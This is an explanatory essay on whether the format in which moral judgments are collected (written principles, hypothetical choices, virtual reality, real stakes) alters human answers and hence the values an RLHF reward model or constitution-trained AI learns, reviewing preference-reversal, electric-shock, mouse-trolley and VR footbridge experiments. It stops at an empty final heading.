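# Does the elicitation format change the values an AI learns from human judgments?

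## How a human judgment becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting text. Developers then train them on human judgments so that they give answers people approve of. Many of these judgments are moral. An annotator, a person paid or recruited to judge AI outputs, may have to decide which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder, or whether a reply about explosives gives too much away. Other judgments reach developers as general principles. In every case, somebody asked people a question in a particular elicitation format, which consists of the question itself, the answer options, the medium, the stakes, and what people know about how their answers will be used. Psychologists have had evidence for more than fifty years that format can change answers. Whether it also changes the values an AI model learns is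 a newer question and harder to test.

### One question in four formats

A researcher could ask people whether they agree that it is right to harm one person to spare several. Their answer is a stated principle, a general claim that a person endorses.

The researcher could instead describe a case. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. Deciding what to do about a described case, when the answer has no consequences, is a hypothetical choice. In an immersive choice, the person acts in a simulation with no real victims, for example by using a lever in virtual reality as the trolley approaches. An enacted choice has real consequences, or the person believes it does. No ethics board would allow an experiment with a real trolley, so experimenters use smaller harms, such as a painful but safe electric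 shock that the person can divert from several volunteers to one.

Philosophers pair the trolley dilemma with the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. One death still saves five people, but the man's death is now the means of saving them rather than a side effect, and killing him requires personal force. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 website visitors. Averaged over countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice when it meant diverting the trolley and 51 percent when it meant pushing the man. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the gap between them, which appeared in all 42 countries.

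That gap is an effect of the case, not the format, because participants saw both cases on the same kind of page with the same kind of pictures. A format effect is a change in answers when the format changes and the case stays the same. Even a hypothetical choice can be posed in several ways. Awad and colleagues, for example, asked what a man in the picture should do, not what participants would do in his place.

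Psychologists usually call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. They call the refusal "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. A person can make either choice without holding the view it is named after. According to a contribution to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, people with psychopathic traits accept sacrificial harm more readily than others, and concern for the greater number is unlikely to be the reason.

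### From comparisons to a reward model

Judgments like these can enter a model's training in two ways. The better known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between its outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

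The training data usually comes from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People find this much easier than writing a good answer. The answer they pick may still be bad, because they only judge whether it is better than the other one.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

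P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a dying friend that an old quarrel is forgotten when it is not. Answer A recommends honesty and answer B recommends a kind lie. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best fit puts the score r(A) about one point above r(B), because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as 11 and 10. If the developers had instead put the same 100 people through a simulated bedside scene and 60 of them had told the lie, the best fit would put r(A) about 0.4 below r(B), and training on those scores would push the language model towards lying.

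In practice, a reward model is usually a language model with an added output that produces a single number. Developers tune it on a whole dataset of comparisons at once, minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). A pair adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged if the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Because all the pairs share one set of parameters, what the model learns from them also affects its scores for texts that no annotator saw. If the way of asking has skewed the annotators' judgments, it can therefore skew those scores too.

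Much of how a question was asked is lost when the judgment becomes training data. Some early interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale with no midpoint for a tie, but Lambert reports that developers still reduced the result to a win or a loss. The standard formula needs a prompt, two answers and a winner, and has no term for the wording of the instructions, the pay or the screen layout. Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, and adds that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods of collecting it. Outsiders can therefore do little to check how much the format mattered.

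The procedure rests on the assumptions that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace these assumptions through several centuries of philosophy and economics in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They choose the name "reward model" deliberately, because the scores are a target for optimisation and not an accurate picture of what people value.

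### From principles to a model

The other route begins with a constitution, a written set of principles that developers use to train or guide a model. Anthropic introduced this method as Constitutional AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* describes the early version, in which the model first criticises its own answers against the principles. The model then picks the safer of two outputs according to the constitution, and these choices replace human feedback on harmlessness. The method has changed a good deal since 2023. In its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution, Anthropic writes that its model Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

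Both routes use comparisons, but people contribute something different to each. In RLHF, people judge particular outputs and the reward model generalises from those judgments. With a constitution, company staff or members of the public supply general principles, and a model applies them to particular outputs. Someone may endorse "the AI should not deceive" and still prefer a kind lie when comparing two answers about a dying friend. The two routes would then produce different training signals from the same person.

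An annotator's comparison does not fit fully into any of the four formats. The annotator reads about a situation and picks an answer, as in a hypothetical choice, but the choice has a consequence because it trains a model that other people will use. The annotator may or may not have that in mind.

### What has to be true for format to matter

For the elicitation format to affect how an AI model behaves, three things must hold in sequence:

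1. A change of format changes the answers that people give.
2. The changed answers change the model that learns from them.
3. The changed model behaves differently.

Most studies test only whether the format changes people's answers, and such a change does not always affect the training data, the reward model or the chatbot. Suppose a new format lowers support for answer A from 80 percent to 65 percent. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict for each pair, the training data do not change. If the developer keeps every vote, the Bradley–Terry gap between the answers shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.6, though A still wins. Even a different reward model may not produce a noticeably different chatbot, because RLHF is only one of several training stages that shape it.

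Even a complete chain would not show which format is right. If people are honest on paper but lie at a simulated bedside, the experiment cannot settle which responses an AI should learn from, because that depends on what the judgments are for.

### Why psychologists speak of constructed preferences

Theories of rational choice explicitly require procedure invariance, which means that a person's order of preference should not depend on the method of asking. If people carry their preferences around with them, the format should hardly matter, because any competent question should bring out the same preferences, just as the heavier of two stones is heavier on both a pan balance and a spring scale.

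Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets that people would rank differently depending on how they were asked. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play, worked on something else for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them, or 73 percent, put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. This is a preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking put the same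 options in opposite orders.

Carelessness does not explain the reversals, because slips should also produce plenty of errors in the other direction, and 83 percent of the students never made one. The bets in that experiment were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also gave 14 students lengthy individual instruction and let them play for money on a roulette wheel. Six reversed at every opportunity and five at some. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet three times out of three but finally priced it at 400 points and the risky one at 550. At those prices, an experimenter could sell him the risky bet for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and start again with a gain of 150 points. When the experimenters explained this kind of "money pump" to students who had reversed, some gave in and revised their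 answers, but two refused and insisted that both sets of answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the two questions prompt different thinking. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it down too little for the poor odds. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the probabilities. Small changes to the pricing question also matter. In another experiment, with different bets, students named the most they would pay for a bet, and reversals were less frequent.

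Economists disliked the finding. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen objections, ran experiments to address them all, and still found the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This limits the finding, but people don't usually answer moral questions under those conditions.

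Slovic concluded that people build complex or unfamiliar preferences while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, rather than reading them off a "master list". Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. In one of his examples, respondents chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives in only 4 percent of cases.

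Moral judgments reverse in the same way. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compares killing one person directly and brutally to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. An earlier conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), reports results for a version in which the direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved 5. Participants who were asked to choose called the direct killing more right in 60 percent of pairs. When participants instead filled in a missing number of lives, their answers implied the same verdict in 92 percent of pairs. A similar gap appeared when 134 undergraduates did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, so it is not just a difference between groups of people.

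Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found much the same with cancer programmes, where better survival competed with relief from a painful symptom. Matching favoured survival in 85 percent of pairs, compared with 60 percent for choice and rating combined. They dropped about 40 percent of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, which suggests that these questions are hard to answer.

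One could object that the tasks involve different questions. This objection has some force for consumer goods, because a person can think a painting is worth more than a bicycle and still want the bicycle. Lemli and Landy reply that it works poorly for ethics, since it is odd to say that an act must save a certain number of lives to be justified and then approve of one that saves fewer. Their reply is plausible for killing and survival, though it may not hold for every moral question.

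No format consistently favours saving lives. People gave lives more weight when choosing in the road-safety case, but when filling in a number (matching) in the killing and cancer cases. One possible explanation is that choice favours whatever seems most important or vivid, such as lives over money or the brutality of a killing over the number of deaths, while matching draws attention to quantities. That explanation is incomplete. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) asked how much punishment negligent people deserve. Choices depended mainly on the harm done, ratings depended more on the degree of negligence, and matching responses depended on whichever of the two the researchers had expressed as a number.

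Annotators for AI companies face questions at least as unfamiliar as these. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF assumes annotators have preferences and that the task captures them, and they report systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. They think some constructed answers are still usable. If an annotator picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, that is a weak preference, and a developer can defensibly train on it. They object to training on variation that follows the surface wording or the order of presentation, and on answers from people who had no view. They expect annotators' preferences to be fairly stable when one output is clearly better, but expect more trouble with judgments of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support.

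## Moral choices with real money and real electric shocks

Apart from a few gambles on a roulette wheel, the choices in the experiments described so far had no real consequences. Annotators' answers are closer to such choices than to actions, so it matters whether people do what they say they would.

Hypothetical choices could fail to predict real ones in two ways. First, they could get the average wrong. If 90 percent of people say they would help a stranger and only 50 percent do, hypothetical choices make people look more helpful than they are. Second, they could fail to predict which individuals will help, even if the averages match. Suppose 70 of 100 people say they would help, and 70 do. If the helpers are 49 of the 70 who said yes and 21 of the 30 who said no, then 70 percent of each group helped, and a person's answer was no use in predicting what that person would do. Answers can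 also get the average wrong but still predict who will give more than others. If everyone gives £10 less than they promised, the average falls by £10, but the people who promised most still give most.

A reward model fitted to the pooled judgments of many annotators mostly learns their average, so who gave which answer makes little difference. Predicting individuals' choices matters more if a developer wants a model to follow one person's values, or selects annotators by their questionnaire answers.

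### Keeping money while someone else takes the shocks

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant a £20 note to use over 20 rounds. In every round, a second volunteer, a stranger to the participant, was due to get an electric shock, and the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock, and paying nothing let the strongest one through. At the end, the researchers multiplied the remaining money by a random number of up to ten, so a person who never paid could go home with as much as £200.

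The experimenters worked hard to make the setup believable. Each participant met the other volunteer, who was in fact an accomplice, and took a mild shock in the chair where that volunteer would sit. The participant then went to another room and, after each decision, watched a video of the volunteer's hand reacting. The video showed real shocks, recorded beforehand. Twenty people did the task this way. Another 26 read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do.

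The readers said they would keep £1.53 of the £20 on average, but the people who faced the real task kept £12.52. Only 7 percent of the readers said they would keep any money, while everyone in the real task kept some. When FeldmanHall and colleagues described the task to 88 other people, 74 percent wrongly predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

Some of the gap probably comes from the answer options. In the written version, readers said whether they would spend their £20 to make sure no shocks got through or keep the money at the other person's expense. In the real version, participants made 20 separate decisions on a sliding scale, so they could pay 40p a round and feel they had done something. The readers' average and standard deviation (£5.43) are almost exactly what you would get if two of the 26 kept the full £20 and 24 kept nothing. It looks as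 though the readers gave all-or-nothing answers, and anyone who would have settled for a compromise had no way to show it.

Disbelief in the shocks is a less likely explanation. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up, and the 15 most convinced of the remaining participants still kept £11.75. Six participants had heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people wrongly believed they were giving a stranger dangerous shocks on an experimenter's orders. One of the six reasoned that nobody could get away with such a deception any more, so these shocks had to be real.

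In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the hypothetical task steadily more like the real one. They gave 63 people a longer written description. Another 18 worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, with imaginary money and an imaginary victim. A final 15 also met the accomplice and took the sample shock. Their task differed from the real one only in that they imagined the money and the shocks, and saw a blue screen instead of the video. The amount people kept rose at every step. In the last version it was not significantly different from the amount in the real task, but with groups of 15 and 20, the study could easily have missed a difference of two or three pounds.

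The last group behaved much the same with no real money at stake, which complicates the obvious explanation of the first study, that real money outweighs scruples. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that people given a bare description have to imagine the situation for themselves and fall back on the most salient rule, which is not to hurt others, whereas a fuller description leaves less to imagine. That is plausible, but the steps also changed the answer options, and making 20 small decisions may be enough to make people compromise repeatedly on a resolution to be generous. On either account, a detailed rehearsal with no real stakes came close to real behaviour, so it could help researchers study how people act without hurting anyone.

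Each version of the task had a different group of participants, so the experiment shows a large shift in the average but doesn't show whether the people who promised the most would also have paid the most.

### One mouse or five

FeldmanHall and colleagues had participants choose between their own gain and sparing a stranger pain. In the trolley dilemma, the person deciding gains nothing and chooses whether to harm one person to prevent a larger harm to others. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) created a real version in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They used mice because human victims would have had to volunteer, and their consent would change the dilemma.

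In the experiment, 192 students came one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter started the timer and stayed in the room. When the timer reached zero, nothing happened, and a colleague immediately told each student that the shock was fake. Another 83 students from the same pool read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

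In the laboratory, 84 percent of the people who stood in front of the cages pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only imagined the choice on paper said they would.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets also compared each student's views on paper with their decision about the mice. All the students had first rated ten written trolley-style dilemmas, the laboratory group one to two weeks earlier. Among students who only imagined the mice, those who approved more of sacrifice in the written dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no connection). Among students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily produce (p = .41). Students with psychopathic traits approved of sacrifice more readily on paper, as in earlier research, but were no more likely than others to press the real button. Empathy and a taste for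 effortful thinking did not predict who pressed it either.

Students who had favoured sacrifice in their written answers were not detectably more likely to press the button, but they pressed it sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

The shift in the average was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of trolley judgments, the dual-process theory of Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. It holds that emotion drives the refusal to sacrifice and deliberate reasoning drives the utilitarian choice. Live mice and a ticking clock should produce more emotion than a paragraph of text, and so more refusals. But participants refused less often, as did participants in some earlier virtual reality experiments.

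### How firm is the failure to predict?

The journal that published the mouse experiment later printed four critical commentaries and a reply. In one commentary, *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) pointed out that the students had rated both how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person in each written dilemma and how appropriate it was not to. The original analysis entered the two ratings separately. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one from the other, arguing that a choice between two options should depend on which one a person prefers. The odds ratio rose to 1.56, with p = .077, or .038 when testing only for a link in the expected direction. The evidence had favoured "no link" by more than five to one in the original analysis, but it favoured neither side when the difference score was used.

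In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction assumes the two ratings are equally variable and equally important, and that the first assumption is demonstrably false. They also warned against relying on marginal results. Both sides have a point, and the data are too limited to settle the dispute. Only about 31 of the 192 students refused to press, so every test of what set them apart depends on that small group. Bostyn and Roets calculated that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74, so it could easily have missed a weaker link. A strong connection between written answers and real acts is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still quite possible.

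A second commentary, *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019), tested whether written answers predicted the imagined choice better than the real one. The difference was not significant (p = .32), even though written answers were a significant predictor of the imagined choice and not of the real one. Evans and Brandt added that the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted the correction. The comparison also calls for caution because the students who imagined the mice apparently did so in the same sitting as the written dilemmas, while the others had a week or two in between. That delay alone could have weakened the connection.

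Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubted that the students believed in the shocks, because Milgram's experiments are so famous. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets had asked the students about this and found that only 12 were certain that no shock would come, but that on average the students were 55 percent sure of it. Many of them therefore made the "real" choice without being sure that anything would happen. However, most of them felt very uncomfortable, and neither removing the sceptics nor adjusting for each student's doubt changed any of the findings.

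Colman and colleagues also object to deception in principle. Experimental economists have banned it since the 1990s, partly because people stay suspicious for months after a deceptive experiment. Bostyn and Roets concede that deception can harm later research but argue that honesty would not have helped here, because the students would have had the same doubts when deciding even if the researchers had really meant to shock the mice. This seems right, since what matters is whether participants believe the set-up, and they may doubt an honest one too.

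Some of the criticism concerned the purpose of such dilemmas. Plunkett and Greene compare them to optical illusions, which aren't meant to measure a person's eyesight. People's different responses to diverting a trolley and pushing a man reveal something about how nearly everyone thinks, even if they don't show how individuals differ. Other critics argued that hypothetical answers show which moral rules people think their community should have, and how they judge others who face such decisions. Most people will never have to choose whom to sacrifice, but they constantly judge those who do. Bostyn and Roets agree that this is worth knowing even if it predicts no one's behaviour. A developer who wants a model to act in ways that people approve of could use hypothetical questions for the same reason.

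### Why the averages move in different directions

Evans and Brandt cite the mouse experiment and the £20 experiment as evidence that real consequences make people more utilitarian. Only the mouse experiment supports this, since more students chose the option with fewer victims in the laboratory. The people in the £20 experiment let a stranger suffer so that they could keep more money, which doesn't show concern for the greater good.

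The two results can still have a common cause. In both experiments, people who faced the real situation followed a simple rule against hurting others less closely than people who answered on paper. Following the rule less closely made people more selfish in the money task, where the rule conflicted with self-interest, and more utilitarian in the mouse task, where it conflicted with the wish to spare the larger group.

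Psychologists suggest that the rule may weaken because people in a calm state are poor at predicting what they will do in an emotional one (the hot–cold empathy gap). Colman and colleagues note that people also overestimate how bad an unpleasant experience will be. A reader may imagine that watching a stranger flinch, or pressing a button to shock a mouse, would be unbearable, but people who actually have to do it find it bearable.

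An experiment by the critics themselves counts against this account, because real stakes made both British and Chinese participants less willing to sacrifice one child's meal to save five. Gold, Colman and Pulford had participants make decisions about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children, and learned that the donation to the orphanage would depend on what they did in a computer animation. In the version that matches the trolley case, five children would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. When the meals were real, 80 percent of British and 49 percent of Chinese participants clicked. When the meals were hypothetical, 91 and 73 percent said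 they would.

Bostyn and Roets reply that the two tasks differ too much to compare. The students in the mouse experiment believed they were about to inflict pain, within seconds, on animals a few feet away. Participants in the other experiment took away a benefit, weeks later, from children on another continent, who would not have had the meals at all without the experimenters' donation. These differences could explain a smaller effect more easily than a reversed one.

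Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets raise the possibility that people in their study answered the hypothetical question with whatever made them look good. This could explain the results of all three tasks, since giving up £20, refusing to shock a mouse and saving five children's lunch all sound decent. But it remains a guess, and one could invent a similar explanation after the fact for almost any pattern. Nobody can yet predict which way the average answer will move when a new moral question becomes a real choice, so a developer could not correct hypothetical answers with a standard adjustment for selfishness or squeamishness.

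The meals experiment also shows how easily a change of case can be mistaken for a change of format. When the meals were the same and only the stakes changed, people were less utilitarian with real stakes. Comparing the real meals task with the standard trolley dilemma would suggest the opposite, because fewer people said they would act in the trolley dilemma than acted in the meals task.

Gold and colleagues also compared people's moral judgments with their actions, which matters because annotators judge acts more often than they perform them. In a later experiment with the orphanage meals, participants could save the five either by clicking the switch or, in a footbridge version, by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly fewer people judged dragging permissible than clicking, but the shares who actually dragged and clicked did not differ significantly.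 Across both versions, what people thought was right was still related to what they did.

Judgments can also depend on whether the case is real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the trolley problem to a setting in which quiz contestants stood to lose their winnings. Some participants judged a described decision, and others judged one that someone was actually making in the laboratory. The two groups' verdicts differed, even though neither group had to make the decision itself. So asking people for judgments instead of choices doesn't get rid of the format problem.

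### Shocks to people, and a second round

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later used human victims in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). Across two studies, they put 794 participants in a room with three of the experimenters' accomplices. Two of the three were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock, and this time the shocks were real. The participant could do nothing, or could redirect the shock to the third person by walking up to them, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn describes in an essay for the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Neither the physical distance to the victims nor their gender significantly affected what people chose.

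Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered a set of traditional written dilemmas, and this time the answers did predict behaviour. The researchers describe the link as moderate, while Bostyn in the essay calls it "only very modest". This experiment had four times as many participants as the mouse experiment, which made a small connection much easier to detect. The result suggests that Plunkett and Greene were right to resist the earlier claim that there was no connection. It also supports Bostyn's more general point. Someone who knew a participant's written answers would have had only a rough idea of what that participant would do.

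In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found a similarly limited link between hypothetical and real choices over a much longer time. The 301 participants had answered six hypothetical trolley questions about human lives four to five years before. In an online experiment, Dickinson replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. Each participant decided whether to pull the lever in 15 layouts, with up to five bonuses on each track. Dickinson then formed groups at random and picked one layout and one decision-maker for each. The decision-maker's choice determined which of the others in the group lost their dollar, but the decision-maker's own dollar was safe.

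People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old questions were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to minimise lost bonuses in every layout where the numbers differed. Those who had at some point let the larger group die by doing nothing were 18 points more likely to let the larger number of bonuses be lost. Dickinson had registered the direction of these predictions in advance, which justifies his one-tailed tests, and both results were significant on those tests. Links on three other measures were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The 18-point figure calls for some caution because only about 5 percent of participants ever let the larger number of bonuses be lost. Because the experiment replaced lives with dollars, it cannot show whether real stakes changed the average response.

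It is still surprising that anything carried over from imaginary deaths to real dollars after four years. Some of what shapes a person's answers to trolley questions must be fairly stable. Dickinson's best guess is a habit of reflection, which he measured with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. But although high scorers were more likely than others to be consistently utilitarian with bonuses, they were less likely to be so with imaginary lives. "Dark" traits such as psychopathy and sadism were associated with harmful choices in the hypothetical cases, but not with more harmful choices when money was at stake. As with the mice, a trait that helps to explain hypothetical answers may be little use for explaining real behavior.

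In the experiment by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, participants watched the accomplices receive the first shock and then faced the same choice again, with the same three people in the same chairs. About a third of participants switched. Bostyn reports that the first choice did not predict the second, which is possible even though two-thirds of people repeated their choice. If 80 percent of people choose to shock the single person in each round, and the two choices are independent, then 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) will give the same answer twice by chance.

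Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain. Someone who had spared the pair in the first round might feel it was now the pair's turn. Others gave reasons that neither standard theory includes. Some thought the single person was already worse off, because the other two at least had each other. Some did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

This is evidence against the idea that real choices reveal a person's true values more clearly than words do. If one real choice cannot predict the same person's next real choice a few minutes later, a written answer from two weeks earlier can hardly be expected to. But the situation had changed by the second round, because some of the people in the chairs had already suffered, so switching was not inconsistent.

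A set of pairwise comparisons would lose this. Suppose a participant shocks the single person in the first round and the pair in the second. If the training data records only which option was chosen each time, the two choices cancel out, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both options the same score. The reward model would learn that the participant doesn't care who gets hurt, when in fact the participant thought nobody should be hurt twice. That view applies to the series of decisions, not to either one alone. Priorities for donated organs also apply across a series of decisions. A developer could keep the information by including the earlier shocks in the description of the second case, but would first have to know that they mattered.

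## Trolley dilemmas on paper and in virtual reality

To study choices about killing, and not only about electric shocks, psychologists use virtual reality (VR). Participants usually wear a headset that shows a three-dimensional scene and shifts the view as they turn their heads. The people they act on are computer-generated. Several research groups have compared choices made in VR with answers to written versions of the same dilemmas.

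### Pushing a virtual man

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) staged the footbridge dilemma in VR for the first time. They randomly assigned 40 psychology students, 35 of them women, to either the VR version or a written one.

The 20 students in VR stood on a footbridge behind a large man, with five people on the tracks ahead. After half a minute, a voice told them to look behind them because a train was coming. About 25 seconds later, the voice said that they could save the people by pushing the large man onto the tracks, that they had to do it now, and that it was their choice. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and then they watched the result.

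The other 20 read the footbridge dilemma on a computer, mixed in with nine other dilemmas. They had ten seconds per question to say whether the act was morally acceptable and whether they would do it. 20 percent called pushing the man acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it, while 70 percent of those in VR pushed him.

Francis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public aged 18 to 68. This time 10 percent of readers called pushing acceptable, 10 percent said they would do it, and 63.3 percent of the people in VR pushed.

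The evidence goes against some obvious explanations for the gap. The joystick probably didn't encourage pushing, because the device made no difference when another 40 students answered written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard. The five people on the tracks shouted for help, but this can't explain most of the pushing, because most participants who pushed did so before the shouting began. Differences in psychopathy probably don't explain the gap either. In the second study, the VR group had scored much higher on a psychopathy questionnaire than the readers, which is odd for groups formed at random, but higher scorers were not significantly more likely to push. In the first study, the two groups had the same average score for the main psychopathic traits.

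In a later experiment, *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* (Francis, Gummerum and colleagues, 2019), the same 48 students did both tasks, so differences between groups could not explain the results. Two-thirds of them had just drunk vodka, which had no detectable effect on their choices. In VR, 34 students pushed the man, but in writing, only 8 called a similar killing acceptable and 6 said they would do it. At least 26 students therefore pushed the virtual man but judged a similar killing unacceptable. The written task used a different dilemma, matched to the footbridge case on features such as physical contact, so the change of dilemma could explain some of the difference.

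### Adding the feel of a body

Moving a joystick feels little like pushing someone to his death. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) tried two ways of adding that physical sensation. In one experiment, 40 students read 15 dilemmas in which the harmful act required muscular force, such as pushing or stabbing. Half answered with keys. The other half used a robotic arm, pushing it forward against resistance like that of a soft object to commit the act, or pulling it back to refuse. Students with the arm chose the harmful act in 54 percent of dilemmas. Students with keys called it acceptable in 33 percent and said they would do it in 41 percent. The difference between 54 and 41 percent fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

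Psychopathic traits did not predict how often students with the arm chose harm, but they did predict how powerfully those students pushed.

For the other experiment, the researchers built a sculpture of a large person's back, with warm silicone under the clothes, and placed it where the virtual man appeared to stand. It toppled only if the participant pushed hard. Of 25 visitors to a university event, 56 percent pushed it over, which was not significantly different from the 63.3 percent who had pushed with a joystick in the earlier study. The feel of a body evidently didn't stop most people, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the written judgments, Francis and colleagues reused the answers of the 30 readers from 2016, so only the evidence about virtual acts is new.

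### Where the gap is smaller

When saving five people only requires diverting a trolley, most people accept the sacrifice even on paper, so the share who accept it has less room to rise in VR. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, including a 2014 experiment in which Patil, Cogoni and colleagues tested 40 people in both formats. On average, participants made the utilitarian choice 76 percent of the time in text and 95 percent in VR. The difference was larger for people who read the text first. People who started in VR tended to give written answers that matched their earlier choices, so answering in one format can change a person's answers in the next.

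*Would you do it?* (Niforatos, Palma and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller difference. Its 30 participants faced five versions of the trolley dilemma, each with a different person on the side track. On paper, they answered "Do you pull the lever?" In VR, they pulled a virtual lever with a hand gesture. They pulled it 76.7 percent of the time on paper and 82 percent of the time in VR (115 and 123 times out of 150). The difference was statistically significant, but the reported statistic corresponds to only 12 changed answers, ten towards pulling and two away from it. The test also treats all 150 answers as independent, although each person gave five, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Who was on the side track mattered far more than the format. In VR, participants sacrificed a child half the time and each of the adults 90 percent of the time.

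The gap between paper and VR is not always large, even for the footbridge dilemma. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues (2021) gave the written version to 47 people and a close copy of the 2016 simulation to 60. About 30 percent of the readers called pushing acceptable, and 43.3 percent of the people in VR pushed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants had signed up for either a VR session or a questionnaire, so the groups may have differed from the start.

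Terbeck and colleagues mainly wanted to know people's reasons, and interviewed everyone afterwards. Readers more often cited abstract principles and consequences for themselves, for example that pushing is against the law. People in VR talked more about the people in the scene. Some of them also said they had acted by mistake or on impulse, which no reader did.

Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that people generally make more utilitarian choices in VR than in text, though the size of the difference varies considerably. The evidence is stronger for the footbridge dilemma than for the lever dilemma. Some of the lever studies they cite had no text group, including one by Navarrete and colleagues in which about 90 percent of 293 people saved the five. That share is similar to those in large surveys, so it is not evidence of a format effect. In driving dilemmas, one pair of experiments found minimal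 differences between text and VR. Pucci and Gagliardi did not follow a formal protocol for a systematic review. The simulations also vary so much in their scenes, controls and questions that an average effect would mean little.

### What a reward model would learn

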